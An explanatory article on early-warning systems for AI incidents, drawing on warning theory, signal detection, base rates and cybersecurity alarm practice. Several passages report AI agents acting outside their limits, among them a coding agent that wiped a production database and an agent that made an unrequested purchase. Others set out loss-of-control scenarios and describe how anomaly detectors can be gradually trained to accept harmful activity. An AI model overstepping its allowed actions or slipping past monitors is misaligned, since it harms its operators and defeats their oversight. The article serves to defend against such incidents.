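# Early warning of AI incidents: what makes a warning actionable, and what cybersecurity and biosafety have learned

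## What an early warning is and when it can be acted on

An early warning is a message that a harm is coming or has begun, sent while people can still prevent or limit it. Meteorologists send such messages before a storm, health authorities when an unusual illness starts to spread, and intelligence analysts when they think one state is preparing to attack another. An early warning system includes the people and instruments that monitor for signs of harm, the rule for raising an alarm, the route the alarm takes, and the officials or engineers who must act on it.

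People have only recently begun to watch artificial intelligence in this way. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools, sometimes act outside the limits their operators set. An AI incident is any event in which an AI system acts outside those limits, or causes or nearly causes harm. Some researchers also expect that more capable systems could escape human control. The general theory of warning comes largely from the study of surprise attacks and of wars that outsiders might have prevented, and much of it also applies to AI.

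### The warning chain

Suppose an AI agent at a software firm begins overwriting the firm's backups, against its instructions. A log records what the agent does to each file (observation). Monitoring software classifies the pattern as unwanted rather than as routine maintenance (interpretation), and raises an alarm when the number of overwritten files passes a limit set by the firm (threshold). An engineer checks that the alarm is real (verification) and passes it to a manager who has the power to stop the agent (transmission). The manager weighs the danger against the cost of halting a service that customers pay for (decision). Staff then shut the agent down and secure the remaining backups (action).

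Observation, interpretation and the threshold come before the alarm, and the time they take is the detection delay. Verification, transmission, decision and action come after the alarm, and the time they take is the response time. If any of these steps fails, the firm is no better off than it would have been without monitoring.

### The lead-time inequality

A warning can succeed only if

detection delay + response time < time to irreversible harm,

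with both sides counted from the moment the trouble starts. Lead time, the interval between the alarm and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm, must in other words be longer than the response time.

Suppose the agent destroys the last good backup at hour 30. The firm can restore everything until then and nothing afterwards. The alarm sounds at hour 2. The last column of the table shows the same alarm on a Saturday, when nobody reads the message for 8 hours.

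| Step | Hours taken | Hour at which the step ends | With the weekend delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Verification | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Transmission | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Decision | 12 | 24 | 32 |
| Action | 3 | 27 | 35 |

On a weekday, the firm has 28 hours of lead time and needs 25, so it has 3 to spare. On the Saturday it needs 33, and the last backup is lost while the manager is still deciding. A better detector would not be enough, because even with an alarm at hour 0 the staff would not finish until hour 33. But if the manager decided in 6 hours instead of 12, the staff would finish at hour 29, in time even on the weekend.

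Everyone in the example knows that hour 30 is the limit, but real responders seldom know their deadline. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a model for an intelligence analyst who faces this uncertainty. The crisis moves from state to state over time, with probabilities that depend on the adversary's intentions and capabilities. After each new signal, the analyst uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the crisis is in a given state. The model then calculates the probability that the attack will come in each future period. If T is the unknown time of the attack, t the time of the alert and L the minimum lead time that a planned response requires, the analyst can estimate the probability that the inequality holds, P(T − t ≥ L).

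In this model, an alert that comes fewer than L periods before the attack counts as a failure, with the full loss that entails. Each period, the analyst therefore chooses between alerting now and waiting for one more signal. Waiting improves the evidence but uses up lead time, while even a correct alert has drawbacks, such as the training that troops miss while they stand ready. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the analyst and the decision maker want the same things, and they leave out disagreement among analysts. Much of the history of failed warnings involves conflicting goals or disagreements of this kind.

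### Warnings that failed after detection

Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 is the classic case, chiefly because of *Pearl Harbor*, a 1962 book by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation. She separated signals, the evidence that pointed to the coming attack, from noise, the mass of evidence that did not. The United States had plenty of signals. According to Stanford University Press's page on the book, they were scattered among several agencies, where some were lost among signs of a Japanese move south or into Siberia, bureaucracy slowed others, and secrecy kept others from the people who needed them. American officials didn't know the date or the exact targets, and they misjudged how much Japan would risk. According to the History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, planners found it hard to believe that Japan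 would start a war it could not hope to win, and earlier indications of an attack had worked like false alarms, making the country less alert.

These failures occurred at different links in the chain. Noise hindered interpretation, secrecy and bureaucracy delayed transmission, and earlier alarms made later ones less credible. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied their model to the weeks before the attack and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misread. They suggest that this kind of reasoning might have helped decision makers, but the claim needs some caution because anyone reviewing 1941 already knows which signals mattered.

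The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, and SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces part of it. Schelling's idea of surprise included dangers that everyone assumes someone else is handling and decisions delayed by internal disagreement. He added that people tend not to act until they are certain the moment for action has come, and by then it has usually passed. In a later essay comparing Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis, Wohlstetter argued that the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision.

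Alexander George and Jane Holl (1997) examine the gap between warning and response in slowly building conflicts in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. They start from the point, on which specialists agree, that preventive action has little chance without early warning. Scholars of conflict prevention have since come to see the gap between warning and response as the central problem. The CIA predicted the war in Bosnia, and General Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations mission in Rwanda, gave clear notice of the genocide there. Outside powers did not act in time in either country. A leader who accepts a warning takes on immediate burdens to prevent a harm that may never arrive, and that nobody will see if the prevention works.

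Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a stricter test because the warning was so good. American intelligence agencies identified the likely invasion, its timing and its plausible forms, and made much of this public. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, by a writer who took part in the run-up, argues that the policy response still fell short of the warning and calls the pattern the "warning paradox". It is open to dispute what response would have been sufficient, and the invasion alone does not settle the question, since a determined attacker may go ahead whatever others do. In a master class at the Council on Foreign Relations, Paul Stares gives the usual names for the two kinds of breakdown: a failure of intelligence, in which nobody clearly warns the decision makers, and a failure of policy response. The cases above show that detection is not enough, but they can't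 be used to estimate how often warnings fail. They are all well known because they ended badly, whereas a warning that averts a disaster tends to look afterwards like a false alarm.

### What makes a warning actionable

An actionable warning is one that reaches someone with the authority and means to respond, and is early, specific and credible enough for them to do so. Each of these properties saves time at some stage of the response. An early warning shortens the delay in detection. A specific one, which names the system, the place and the likely hour, is quicker to verify and gives the decision maker a choice between definite actions, whereas "Japan may attack somewhere in the Pacific" supports hardly any. A credible one spares the recipient from checking everything again from the beginning. Who receives the warning matters because each relay adds hours, and because even an accurate warning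 fails if it stops with someone who cannot act on it.

Preparing the response in advance may save the most time. In the firm's case, the decision takes 12 of the 25 hours after the alarm. If the manager had settled beforehand that a verified alarm of this type means shutting the agent down, and the decision took 1 hour, action on the weekend alarm would come at hour 24. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, each level of alert corresponds to a response that planners have already worked out. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) goes further for some AI emergencies and proposes automatic circuit-breakers, like the halts that stop trading on a falling stock market or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. One reason is that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can decide what to do, in which case better preparation by the manager would not be enough.

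AI companies already have a partial version of this arrangement: several have written safety frameworks that tie particular test results to particular safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, records that in 2025 several developers announced either that new models had set off early-warning alerts or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a crossed threshold. They applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Those alerts concerned what a model can do. Warning arrangements were weaker for a system already slipping out of control. In July 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds at which an incident should trigger an emergency response,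 so an observer who saw something alarming would have had no agreed way to say how bad it was or who had to act.

The properties also conflict with one another. The earliest signs are usually the vaguest, so a sender who waits until a warning is specific and certain may use up the whole lead time. But sending a warning on weak evidence leads to more false alarms, which reduce credibility.

### Leading signs, lagging signs and near misses

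An indicator is an observable sign that a harm is more likely. A leading indicator appears before the harm, as rising water upstream does before a flood. A lagging indicator, such as the number of flooded houses, measures harm that has already happened. Lagging indicators tend to be more reliable and are often easier to measure, but they help prevent harm only when it is still growing or likely to recur.

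Whether an event is a leading or a lagging indicator depends on the harm being considered. A deleted database is a lagging indicator of lost data, but it may also be a leading indicator of a larger harm if it shows that an agent ignores instructions and that nobody was in a position to stop it.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an agent tries to overwrite backups but lacks permission. It counts as an AI incident in the broad sense, even though it did no damage. Near misses are useful because they can expose the same weakness as a disaster while there is still time to repair it. But people usually notice and report an event because it did damage, so near misses are easily missed or left unreported. Whether an event could have caused harm is also a matter of judgement.

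### Loss of control and its grades

Loss of control is the gravest harm that an AI warning system could monitor for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Such a scenario would require systems that are capable of undermining human control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity. The report distinguishes these scenarios from the unintended behaviour that AI systems already show. It also notes that experts disagree widely, with some finding the scenarios implausible and others considering human extinction a possible outcome.

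Once a situation meets this definition, the time for easy prevention has passed, so a useful early warning has to rest on signs that appear before control is lost. Gruetzemacher, who adopts the same definition, notes that a response plan still has a purpose when regaining control is extremely costly, but that when it is impossible, the only protection left is what people did beforehand to make systems and institutions harder to overwhelm.

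Other definitions of loss of control draw the boundary elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to "no clear path to regaining control" and includes cases in which people passively hand over control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves out of its discussion. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which, read literally, could cover many ordinary malfunctions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption by AI alone can cause humans to lose control, even if no AI gains it. If so, monitoring only for AI systems gathering power would miss part of the danger.

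Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, dealt with the confusion by sorting events into three grades based on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. Two of their examples are real: a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite an instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
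- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually pull the systems offline.
- **Strict loss of control** covers harm that is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

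The threshold between deviation and the bounded grade is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 American risk assessment, in which a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a damage estimate; 8 of these fell into the bounded grade and 4 into the strict one. The grades are rough because the same estimate of economic damage stands in for both severity and persistence, so an event that does little economic damage but is very hard to stop cannot be graded properly. This gap matters for early warning because how hard a process is to stop largely determines the response time.

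In this scheme a deviation is not yet loss of control, but Stix and colleagues say that some contained deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for the higher grades. The AI agent escapes of 2026 therefore deserve attention as possible warnings, as well as for the damage they did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases, which would leave a long lead time if someone recognises the early stages. Stix and colleagues doubt that this will be easy, because people may be unable to tell when they lost control until the damage appears. They also warn that if every deviation is called loss of control, the people who receive the warnings will learn to discount them. A report that an agent has deleted a database is therefore more useful if it also covers how hard the agent was to stop, what else it could reach,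 and whether the same thing could happen again.

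## False alarms against missed events

Every warning system needs a rule for how much evidence is enough to raise an alarm. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss more real events. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the mid-twentieth century, describes this trade-off mathematically and also applies to medical tests, storm warnings and the monitoring of AI agents.

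### Two distributions and a threshold

Suppose a company runs an AI agent on a million tasks a day, and in 10 of those runs the agent escapes the limits the company has set. Monitoring software gives each run a suspicion score. The scores form two overlapping bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, with an average of 0 for harmless runs and 3 for escapes. A legitimate clean-up job that deletes thousands of files might score 2.5, while an escape that looks much like ordinary work might score only 2. No threshold separates all the escapes from all the harmless runs.

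Statisticians call the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, d′ ("d-prime"). Here it is 3. It depends on the quality of the detector, while the company chooses the threshold.

| Threshold score | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | False alarms a day | Escapes caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 96% | 100,000 | 9.6 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 10,000 | 7.5 |
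| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | 1,000 | 4.6 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 24% | 100 | 2.4 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It starts at the corner where the system never raises an alarm and ends at the corner where it always does. A detector that guesses at random produces a straight diagonal between those corners, and better detectors produce curves that bend further above it. Changing the threshold only moves the company to another point on the same curve. To catch more escapes without more false alarms, the company needs a detector with a higher curve, which requires better information about the runs.

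Researchers often summarise a detector by the area under its curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The detector in the table has an area of about 0.98, but at 1,000 false alarms a day it misses more than half of the escapes. When real events are rare, only the far left end of the curve matters, because there are so many harmless cases that even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms.

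### The base rate

Now suppose the company buys a much better detector, with a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day it flags 9.9 of the 10 escapes. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless runs, which is about 1,000. Of roughly 1,010 alarms, 1% are real. The general formula for predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, comes from Bayes' theorem:

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

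When an event is rare, even a detector that is 99% sensitive can give mostly false alarms. People tend to assume that its alarms are nearly always right because they consider the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

Stefan Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that when intrusions are rare, the false-positive rate limits intrusion-detection software far more than its ability to recognise attacks. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about 10 records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, of which two are intrusions. Even if the software caught both, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, catching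 only 70% of intrusions would reduce the share of real alarms only to 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the site's one security officer would face 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of all alarms would be real.

Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. A few of the best came close to meeting the requirement, including the top performer in an evaluation for DARPA, the American defence research agency. However, detection rates in that evaluation fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. Axelsson acknowledged that his own figures were assumptions. His choice to treat 10 records as one event was also an assumption.

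For AI agents too, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is a demanding standard if measured per run but not if measured per action. If a harmless run contains 500 actions and the errors are independent, a rate of 0.1% per action will produce at least one false alarm in about 39% of such runs.

Axelsson also calculated the chance that an event is harmless when no alarm sounds. At his site, it is close to 100% whatever the detector's sensitivity, because almost all events are harmless. Similarly, a broken detector that never raised an alarm would still correctly classify about 99.999% of the company's runs. A long period without alarms is therefore poor evidence that a detector works, and the company would have to stage some escapes to test it.

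Adding a second check can raise predictive value. Suppose another program reads the full record of every flagged run, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If its errors are independent of the detector's, it confirms 8.9 of the 9.9 real escapes and 10 of the 1,000 false alarms. The company now has about 19 alarms a day, of which 47% are real. But overall sensitivity drops to 0.99 × 0.90, or 89%, so the company misses about one escape a day instead of one every 10 days.

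### When a doubtful alarm justifies action

Whether a 1% chance of an escape is enough to act on depends on what it costs to act. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, C the cost of acting, L the loss from a real event and e the share of that loss that acting prevents. If the company does nothing, its expected loss is pL. If it acts, it pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. Acting is the cheaper choice when

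C + p(1 − e)L < pL, which simplifies to p > C/(eL).

This is the cost-loss rule. Forecasters often use a simpler version that assumes complete protection (e = 1), so the threshold is C/L.

Suppose pausing a run costs $100,000, an escape causes $100 million of damage, and a pause prevents half of that damage. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds $100,000 / $50 million, or 0.2%. If an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, pausing costs $100,000 and prevents $500,000 of damage on average, even though 99 out of 100 such pauses are unnecessary.

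The rule also shows why lead time is valuable. If the alarm comes so late that a pause prevents only 5% of the damage, the threshold rises to 2% and the same alarm no longer justifies a pause. Cheaper responses lower the threshold. If pausing a run costs the company $10,000, it should pause at a probability of 0.02%, which is a good reason to design reversible responses in advance.

The company can also use the rule to decide what to do when the detector flags a run but the second check clears it. The chance of an escape is still about 0.1%, because the second check misses a tenth of real escapes. That is below the 0.2% threshold, so the company should let the run continue. But if an escape would cost $300 million, the threshold would be 0.07%, and the company should pause the run despite the second check.

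### What the rule leaves out

The rule considers one alarm at a time, but the same reviewers must handle all thousand alarms a day. If each alarm takes half an hour to review, the company needs 63 people working eight-hour days. Five reviewers can examine only 80 alarms. If they pick these at random, they find on average fewer than one of the 10 escapes, so the whole system catches about 8% of escapes even though the detector flags 99%. Security analysts in many organisations already have queues like this. The second check would cut the work to about nine and a half hours a day, which may matter more to a company with few reviewers than the extra escape the check misses.

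The 47% figure assumes that the two checks make independent errors, which is often wrong. Two programs that read the same logs, or that rely on similar AI models, tend to raise false alarms on the same harmless runs. If the second check wrongly confirms 10% of the detector's false alarms instead of 1%, only 8% of the remaining alarms are real. If it confirms half of them, the share falls below 2% and the check has helped very little. The company can't work out this overlap from the accuracy of each check on its own, but it can measure it by running both checks on the same sample of harmless runs and counting how often they are wrong together.

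If the company instead raises an alarm whenever either check flags an escape, correlation determines how much the second check improves sensitivity. With independent errors, sensitivity rises from 99% to 99.9%. If the second check catches only escapes that the detector already catches, sensitivity stays at 99%, and the only effect is about 10,000 more false alarms a day.

The base rate is the hardest number to obtain. With one escape a day instead of 10, only 0.1% of the detector's alarms are real, and the cost-loss rule no longer justifies a $100,000 pause. It justifies one only above about two escapes per million runs. If the company thoroughly examined a million runs and found no escapes, a standard statistical rule of thumb would let it be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3 in a million, so it still wouldn't know whether an alarm justifies a pause. The invented case is also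 extreme, since 10 escapes a day at $100 million each would cost a billion dollars a day. A real company would face either fewer escapes or much less costly ones. For events such as the biological attacks that BioWatch, an American network of air samplers, is meant to detect, there are hardly any past cases from which to estimate a rate. Past rates may also be a poor guide after a company releases a new model or gives an old one new tools.

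When the base rate is uncertain, the company can still calculate the rate at which its decision would change and judge whether the true rate is plausibly higher. It can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is too expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

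### Signals that build up over time

Some dangers show up as a small, lasting change. An agent that usually has 20 access requests refused each day might begin to have 25. No single day looks alarming, because the daily count normally varies with a standard deviation of 5. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control, detects such changes by adding up small excesses until their total crosses an alarm threshold.

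On day t, with a count of x, the company calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x − m − k),

where m is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half of the change that the company wants to detect. It raises the alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The max(0, …) part stops a run of quiet days from building up a credit that could hide later trouble.

Here m is 20 and k is 2.5, so only the part of each count above 22.5 raises the sum. Let h be 20. Suppose the counts on seven days are 24, 26, 23, 27, 25, 28 and 26, none of which would stand out by itself. The sum after each day is 1.5, 5, 5.5, 10, 12.5, 18 and 21.5, so it passes h and sets off the alarm on the seventh day.

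A higher limit means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. The table gives standard approximations for normally distributed daily counts that rise by one standard deviation.

| Limit h, in standard deviations | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 days | 6 days |
| 4 | 336 days | 8 days |
| 5 | 930 days | 10 days |

Accepting two more days of delay makes false alarms almost three times rarer. If the company instead set a limit on single days that also gave one false alarm every 336 days, it would need about 25 days on average to notice the change, compared with 8 for CUSUM. But a single-day limit will often catch a sudden large jump at once, so it makes sense to use both methods.

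If a company uses this method to watch 1,000 agents separately, and each produces one false alarm every 336 days, it will get about three false alarms a day. The method also needs a stable picture of normal behaviour. If legitimate work changes, the sum rises for harmless reasons, but if the software keeps updating the average, it can come to treat a slow, harmful change as normal. Axelsson describes the same problem in intrusion detection, where an attacker can gradually train a self-learning system to accept illegitimate activity as normal. A warning that takes eight days to arrive is useful only if the harm takes longer than that to become irreversible.

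### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

The cost-loss rule can recommend acting on alarms even when 99% of them are false. The rule assumes that people will respond to the hundredth alarm as they did to the first. Many specialists doubt this, citing alarm fatigue or the "cry-wolf effect". In 2000, Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. He concluded from them that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reviews other laboratory work in which people responded more slowly to alarms with a low predictive value.

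Most of the field evidence comes from official tornado warnings in the United States, about three quarters of which are false alarms. Meteorologists call this share the false-alarm ratio. It equals one minus the predictive value and differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether similar tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 did more harm in parts of the country with a higher false-alarm ratio. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They found the same pattern when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. However, they did not observe how people responded to warnings, so the link to ignored warnings is an inference. Places with many false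 alarms may also differ in ways that the model missed.

They also found that false alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size on casualties, and concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms in exchange for more detection, or the reverse. The service has moved its threshold since 2012, and false alarms have decreased, but so have lead times and the share of tornadoes it warns about. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that he saw merit in reducing false alarms, though his own earlier result gives little reason to expect a large net gain.

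Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to measuring actual behaviour. Between 2008 and 2010 they telephoned households soon after 17 tornado events or warnings and completed 804 interviews. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action. In their model, a 10-percentage-point increase in the ratio reduced the odds of taking any action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, older people were heavily overrepresented, and the researchers urge significant caution.

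Their respondents also had little idea how common false alarms were. About 65% rated them as very rare, although more than half of the warnings in most of the areas were false. The actual false alarm ratio did not predict what people believed once the model took other factors into account. If false alarms do change behaviour, they apparently do so without people knowing how common they are.

A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States in 2016 and matched their answers to county records. The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. Those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. 58% said that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, while 38% said they would second-guess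 them.

The null result is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. The average false-alarm ratio in these counties was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been false. Ratios this high leave little room for variation, so an effect would be hard to detect. Stated intentions are also poor evidence of how people will act after a false alarm.

Experiments can vary false alarms directly. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. LeClerc's dissertation describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 354 students in the final analysis. Salting cost $1,000 in play money and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the cost-loss rule recommends salting when the chance of freezing is above 20%. A computer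 aid advised the volunteers, and the experimenters varied the chance of freezing at which it recommended salting. The results of its advice over 60 nights, 18 of them freezing, were as follows.

| Aid recommends salt from | Times it did so | False alarms | Share false | Freezes caught, of 18 | Cost of always following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 18 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 16 | $55,000 |
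| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 12 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 7 | $70,000 |

The cheapest policy for someone who always follows the aid's advice produces 64% false alarms. A manager who worries about the cry-wolf effect might raise the threshold to 40%, but the aid would then miss 11 of the 18 freezes. Raising the threshold is worthwhile only if people become much more willing to follow the advice.

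According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn found a significant, moderate cry-wolf effect, which they believed was the first shown in a controlled experiment on weather decisions. Lim and colleagues cite the same study as evidence against the effect because lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. Both descriptions could be accurate if only large differences in false alarms affect compliance.

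In an earlier experiment in LeClerc's dissertation, participants followed the aid's advice for an average of only three nights before abandoning it. The aid recommended salt on 42 of 60 nights, and 25 of those recommendations were false alarms. In another experiment, participants who began with poor forecasts did not recover their trust when the forecasts improved.

The evidence leans towards false alarms having a real but moderate effect on how people respond to later warnings, and the effect varies with the setting. People don't generally stop responding altogether, as the villagers do in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, although this may happen in some places. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor of Carnation recalls waiting at an evacuation site after each alarm and finding that nobody came. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to engineers who monitor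 AI agents. They see many more alarms than a household in Alabama does, which probably makes fatigue worse, but they can also investigate the cause of each one.

Besides raising the threshold, forecasters can include a probability in the warning. In LeClerc's experiments, people made better decisions and trusted forecasts more when the forecast did so. If a message gives a 1% chance of an escape and recommends a pause because pausing would cause little disruption, a harmless run does not prove it wrong, as it would a message that simply announced an escape. Explanations may also help. LeClerc cites research in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause, and Trainor and colleagues found that the public distinguishes between a reasonable warning of an event that did not happen and a warning that nobody should have issued.

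*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues that researchers should analyse false alarms as deeply as correct detections. For example, if one backup program caused 300 of last week's false alarms, an engineer who discovers this can correct the detector without raising its threshold for everything else.

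## Alarms inside a computer network

A large company's computers record far more activity than anyone could read. John Mulligan, chief financial officer of the American retailer Target, told senators in 2014 that the company logged more than a billion events on an average day. Software reduced these to a few hundred for the security staff, who opened dozens of cases from them (Senate Commerce Committee, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, 2015). Staff who handle such alarms work in a security operations centre, or SOC.

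### From a log entry to an alarm

Suppose an intruder has stolen the password of a clerk in a firm's accounts department. At 2 a.m. he logs in as the clerk, searches the network for other computers, and copies a program onto a server that holds customer records. The login system records the time. Monitoring software on the server, called endpoint detection and response, records the new program as it starts. A network sensor records which machines connected to each other. All these records go to a central system that stores, searches and compares them, called a SIEM (security information and event management).

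A company can detect only what it records. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a yearly review of break-ins investigated by Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, describes intruders who settle on routers and similar devices that cannot run endpoint security software. Those who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for an average of 393 days. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they can no longer find out how the intruder got in.

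The simplest detection method compares each record with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or an internet address that criminals use. Matching is fast, but it misses attacks that nobody has described yet, so it would miss the program on the clerk's server if that program were new. It also misses old attacks that have changed. David Wagner, president of the security company Entrust, told the senators that attackers can alter their tools just enough to get past such defences.

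A broader signature catches more variants of an attack but also flags more innocent activity. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an analyst describes a customer that apparently sold folding tables. Every sale set off an alarm, because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data. The SOC could not switch the signature off because it also caught real attacks.

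Anomaly detection compares activity with a record of what is normal. The clerk usually works in the daytime and uses three servers, so a login at 2 a.m. followed by a search of the whole network stands out, even if the intruder's tools are new. But this method misses an intruder who behaves like the person he is impersonating. If the intruder had logged in at 10 a.m. and opened only the clerk's usual files, the software would have had little to detect. Wagner pointed out that an employee browsing for a printer does the same thing to a network as an attacker mapping it. Anomaly detection can also miss an intruder who was already active when the record of normal activity was made.

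Harmless changes also look abnormal. One SOC in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues saw a flood of unusual network traffic, which turned out to come from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about. An analyst elsewhere had been misled by a customer whose network went quiet on Fridays because its staff worked a different week. In *M-Trends 2026*, a Mandiant executive advises companies to rely less on fixed signatures and more on behaviour, since attackers now change their tools and addresses so quickly (Kutscher, 2026). The advice makes sense, but following it will probably give analysts more alarms from harmless changes to explain.

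Correlation combines signals that are each too weak to justify an alarm. Suppose that on a given night 1 in 100 of the firm's accounts has a harmless late login, 1 in 200 searches the network and 1 in 500 starts a new program on a server. If these events were independent, all three would coincide on one account in 10 million. A firm with 5,000 accounts that raised an alarm only when all three coincided would get one false alarm about every five and a half years. In practice system administrators do all three during night maintenance, so false alarms would be much more common. The rule also misses an intruder who skips one of the steps or spreads them over a month.

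The analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed trusted correlated alarms more than those from any single tool, partly because they had written the correlation rules themselves for the network they were watching. But a rule that combines unreliable alerts has some of the same faults.

### Triage, escalation and isolation

An analyst must now decide whether the alarm about the clerk is real. She might ask whether the activity is still going on, what else ran on the server, and whether the clerk is travelling. The alarm often contains little information to help her. Some commercial tools provide a one-sentence description and keep the reasons for the alarm secret, and encryption can hide the traffic that set it off.

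Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often reported security events that had not happened, and 2 disagreed. Nearly half received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, but some received more than 100,000 in centres with fewer than 20 analysts. If 20 analysts split 100,000 alerts, each would have less than six seconds per alert in an eight-hour day, so software has to discard or group most alerts first.

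The 99% in the study's title is one lead analyst's estimate. Other interviewees helped explain it by distinguishing false alarms, which report security events that did not occur, from what one called "benign triggers", which are correct detections of something the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow. For example, a signature may identify an outdated version of Java on hundreds of machines that a company has chosen not to update. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the alarms analysts dismiss are benign triggers.

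Both kinds of alarm take up an analyst's time and reduce predictive value, but they need different fixes. An engineer can prevent false alarms by correcting the detector. To prevent benign triggers, the SOC has to give the detector information about the organisation, such as its working hours or its list of old machines. This usually means creating exceptions, which can hide real attacks. If the SOC silences every alert about outdated Java, for example, it may miss an intruder who exploits that software.

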